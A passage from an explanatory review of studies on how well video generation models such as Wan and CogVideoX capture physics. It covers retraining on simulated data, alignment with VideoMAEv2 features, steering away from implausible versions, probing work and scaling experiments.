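They therefore built a set of 72,000 simulated videos covering 20 types of interaction. They retrained Wan2.2 5B on 16 of the types and kept the other four for testing. They also added a component that converts the numbers in the prompt into a form the model can use more easily. The table shows the results for one of the two retrained versions on all 100 test scenes.

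| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity error (%) | 94.9 | 69.1 |
| Friction error (%) | 130.3 | 70.6 |
| Speed error (%) | 85.8 | 45.6 |
| Distance moved, as a share of the correct distance (%) | 6 | 59 |
| Both halves of a pair correct, standard prompts (%) | 0.0 | 15.0 |

Most of the improvement in gravity came from the videos, because retraining without the extra component had already reduced the error to 71.0%. Part of the gain may have come simply from objects now moving, which they had hardly done before.

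On the four types of interaction left out of training, the speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%, depending on the version. This is good evidence that scarce data is one cause and that the model learned more than the specific scenes in its training data. But the test scenes used familiar objects and the same range of physical values as the training scenes, so they resemble new combinations of known elements rather than the out-of-range tests that Kang and colleagues' models failed.

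The retrained models also improved on separate collections of real and simulated videos. The gains in outcomes were less consistent. With more detailed prompts, the other retrained version got both halves of a pair right 4.8% of the time, down from 8.3% before training.

### Better physics from ordinary videos

Scarce physical data may not be the only cause of these errors. In *VideoREPA*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a model with ordinary videos instead of new physical footage. They first compared the generator CogVideoX-2B with VideoMAEv2, a model that analyses videos and has less than a twentieth as many parameters. VideoMAEv2's internal features were much better for predicting whether two objects would touch.

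The researchers then trained the generator to relate the parts of a video to each other as VideoMAEv2 does. For any two patches i and j, in the same frame or different frames, let yᵢⱼ be the similarity of VideoMAEv2's features and hᵢⱼ the similarity of the generator's. Alongside the usual training error, the new formula penalises the average of

|hᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ|

The table shows the percentage of clips that the automatic judge from VideoPhy rated physically plausible.

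| Version of CogVideoX | 2B | 5B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.6 | 32.3 |
| More training with the usual formula | 23.2 | not reported |
| Training to match VideoMAEv2 | 29.7 | 40.1 |

The middle row matters most for explaining the errors. Changing the training goal helped, while more training with the usual goal did not. Ordinary video evidently contains useful information about physics that models do not learn with the usual goal.

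Data may still be important despite this result, because VideoMAEv2 had learned from its own large collection of videos and the generator benefited from it indirectly. The scores also come from a model judge, and such judges can reward smooth motion. The smaller model made a similar gain with VideoPhy-2's judge, from 68.0% to 72.5%.

### Steering away from an impossible version

*Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) describes a method that improved some results without any training. A language model works out how the event in a prompt should unfold, then describes a version that breaks the relevant physical law. For water vapour meeting cold glass, the impossible version has droplets covering the glass from the start.

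The video model removes noise for both descriptions in parallel. At each step, the method pushes the wanted clip away from the impossible one. If ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the model's noise estimates for the two versions, the corrected estimate is

ε⁺ + λ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) / ‖ε⁺ − ε⁻‖

Dividing by the length of the difference keeps the push equally strong throughout. Otherwise, the push would be weakest at the beginning, when the broad layout and movement take shape.

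On PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws, Wan2.1 14B's score rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and CogVideoX-5B's from 0.47 to 0.49. The physics scores on VideoPhy hardly changed, staying at 0.35 for Wan and rising from 0.39 to 0.40 for CogVideoX. The videos still often showed chemical reactions incorrectly.

Wan's gain means that the unmodified network could already produce more plausible clips than it normally did. But better physical reasoning explains only part of the gain. When Hao and colleagues replaced the impossible version with Wan's standard description of things to avoid, the score still reached 0.47. The language model also supplied knowledge about the event that the video model may not have had.

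*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) is among the papers arguing that video models contain more information about physics than their videos show. The evidence is that physical properties are easier to read from a network's internal activity than from its output.

In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (November 2026) questions this comparison because the network computes its output from its internal activity. The study tested models that generate human movement as body positions, not images. When Ghorbani tuned the methods for reading the activity and the output equally well, the activity provided almost no information about balance or flight beyond what was in the output. One model's activity contained some extra information early in noise removal, but this advantage faded as the movement took shape.

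### The case for scale and better data

OpenAI presented Sora as evidence that larger video models could become simulators of the physical world. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) likewise says that current models have learned physical principles from massive collections of video. Its example is a Veo 3 clip in which a basketball bounces downstairs with realistic gravity and deformation. A single good clip is weak evidence, because the model's training data may have included many similar ones.

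The strongest evidence for this view comes from Kang and colleagues' own study. In a further experiment, a red ball and four other objects fell and collided. The four came from eight types, giving 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten combinations for testing, trained models on up to 60 others, and had people mark the clips that looked physically wrong.

| Model size (parameters) | Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal clips, familiar combinations (%) | Abnormal clips, new combinations (%) |
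|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3 | 67 |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3 | 18 |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2 | 10 |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3 | 24 |

Both variety and model size helped. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the gains in the first three rows don't come from longer training. But the number of videos rose with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity.

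Most everyday scenes are new combinations of familiar things. If a training set covers enough of them, a model may rarely need to go beyond its range, and copying similar cases would be good enough for most clips. The results of WROP and PhysResponse fit this argument, since training on the right events improved both models.

The argument is weaker for simulators, which have to handle unusual conditions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current video models capture patterns that correlate with physics but don't enforce its laws. It leaves open whether a model can learn those laws from video alone or also has to act on its surroundings and observe the effects.

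Kang and colleagues tried their 456-million-parameter model on the constant-speed task and found no improvement outside the training range. Wan2.2 14B has about 30 times as many parameters and was trained on far more varied footage, so these results don't settle this question for today's models.
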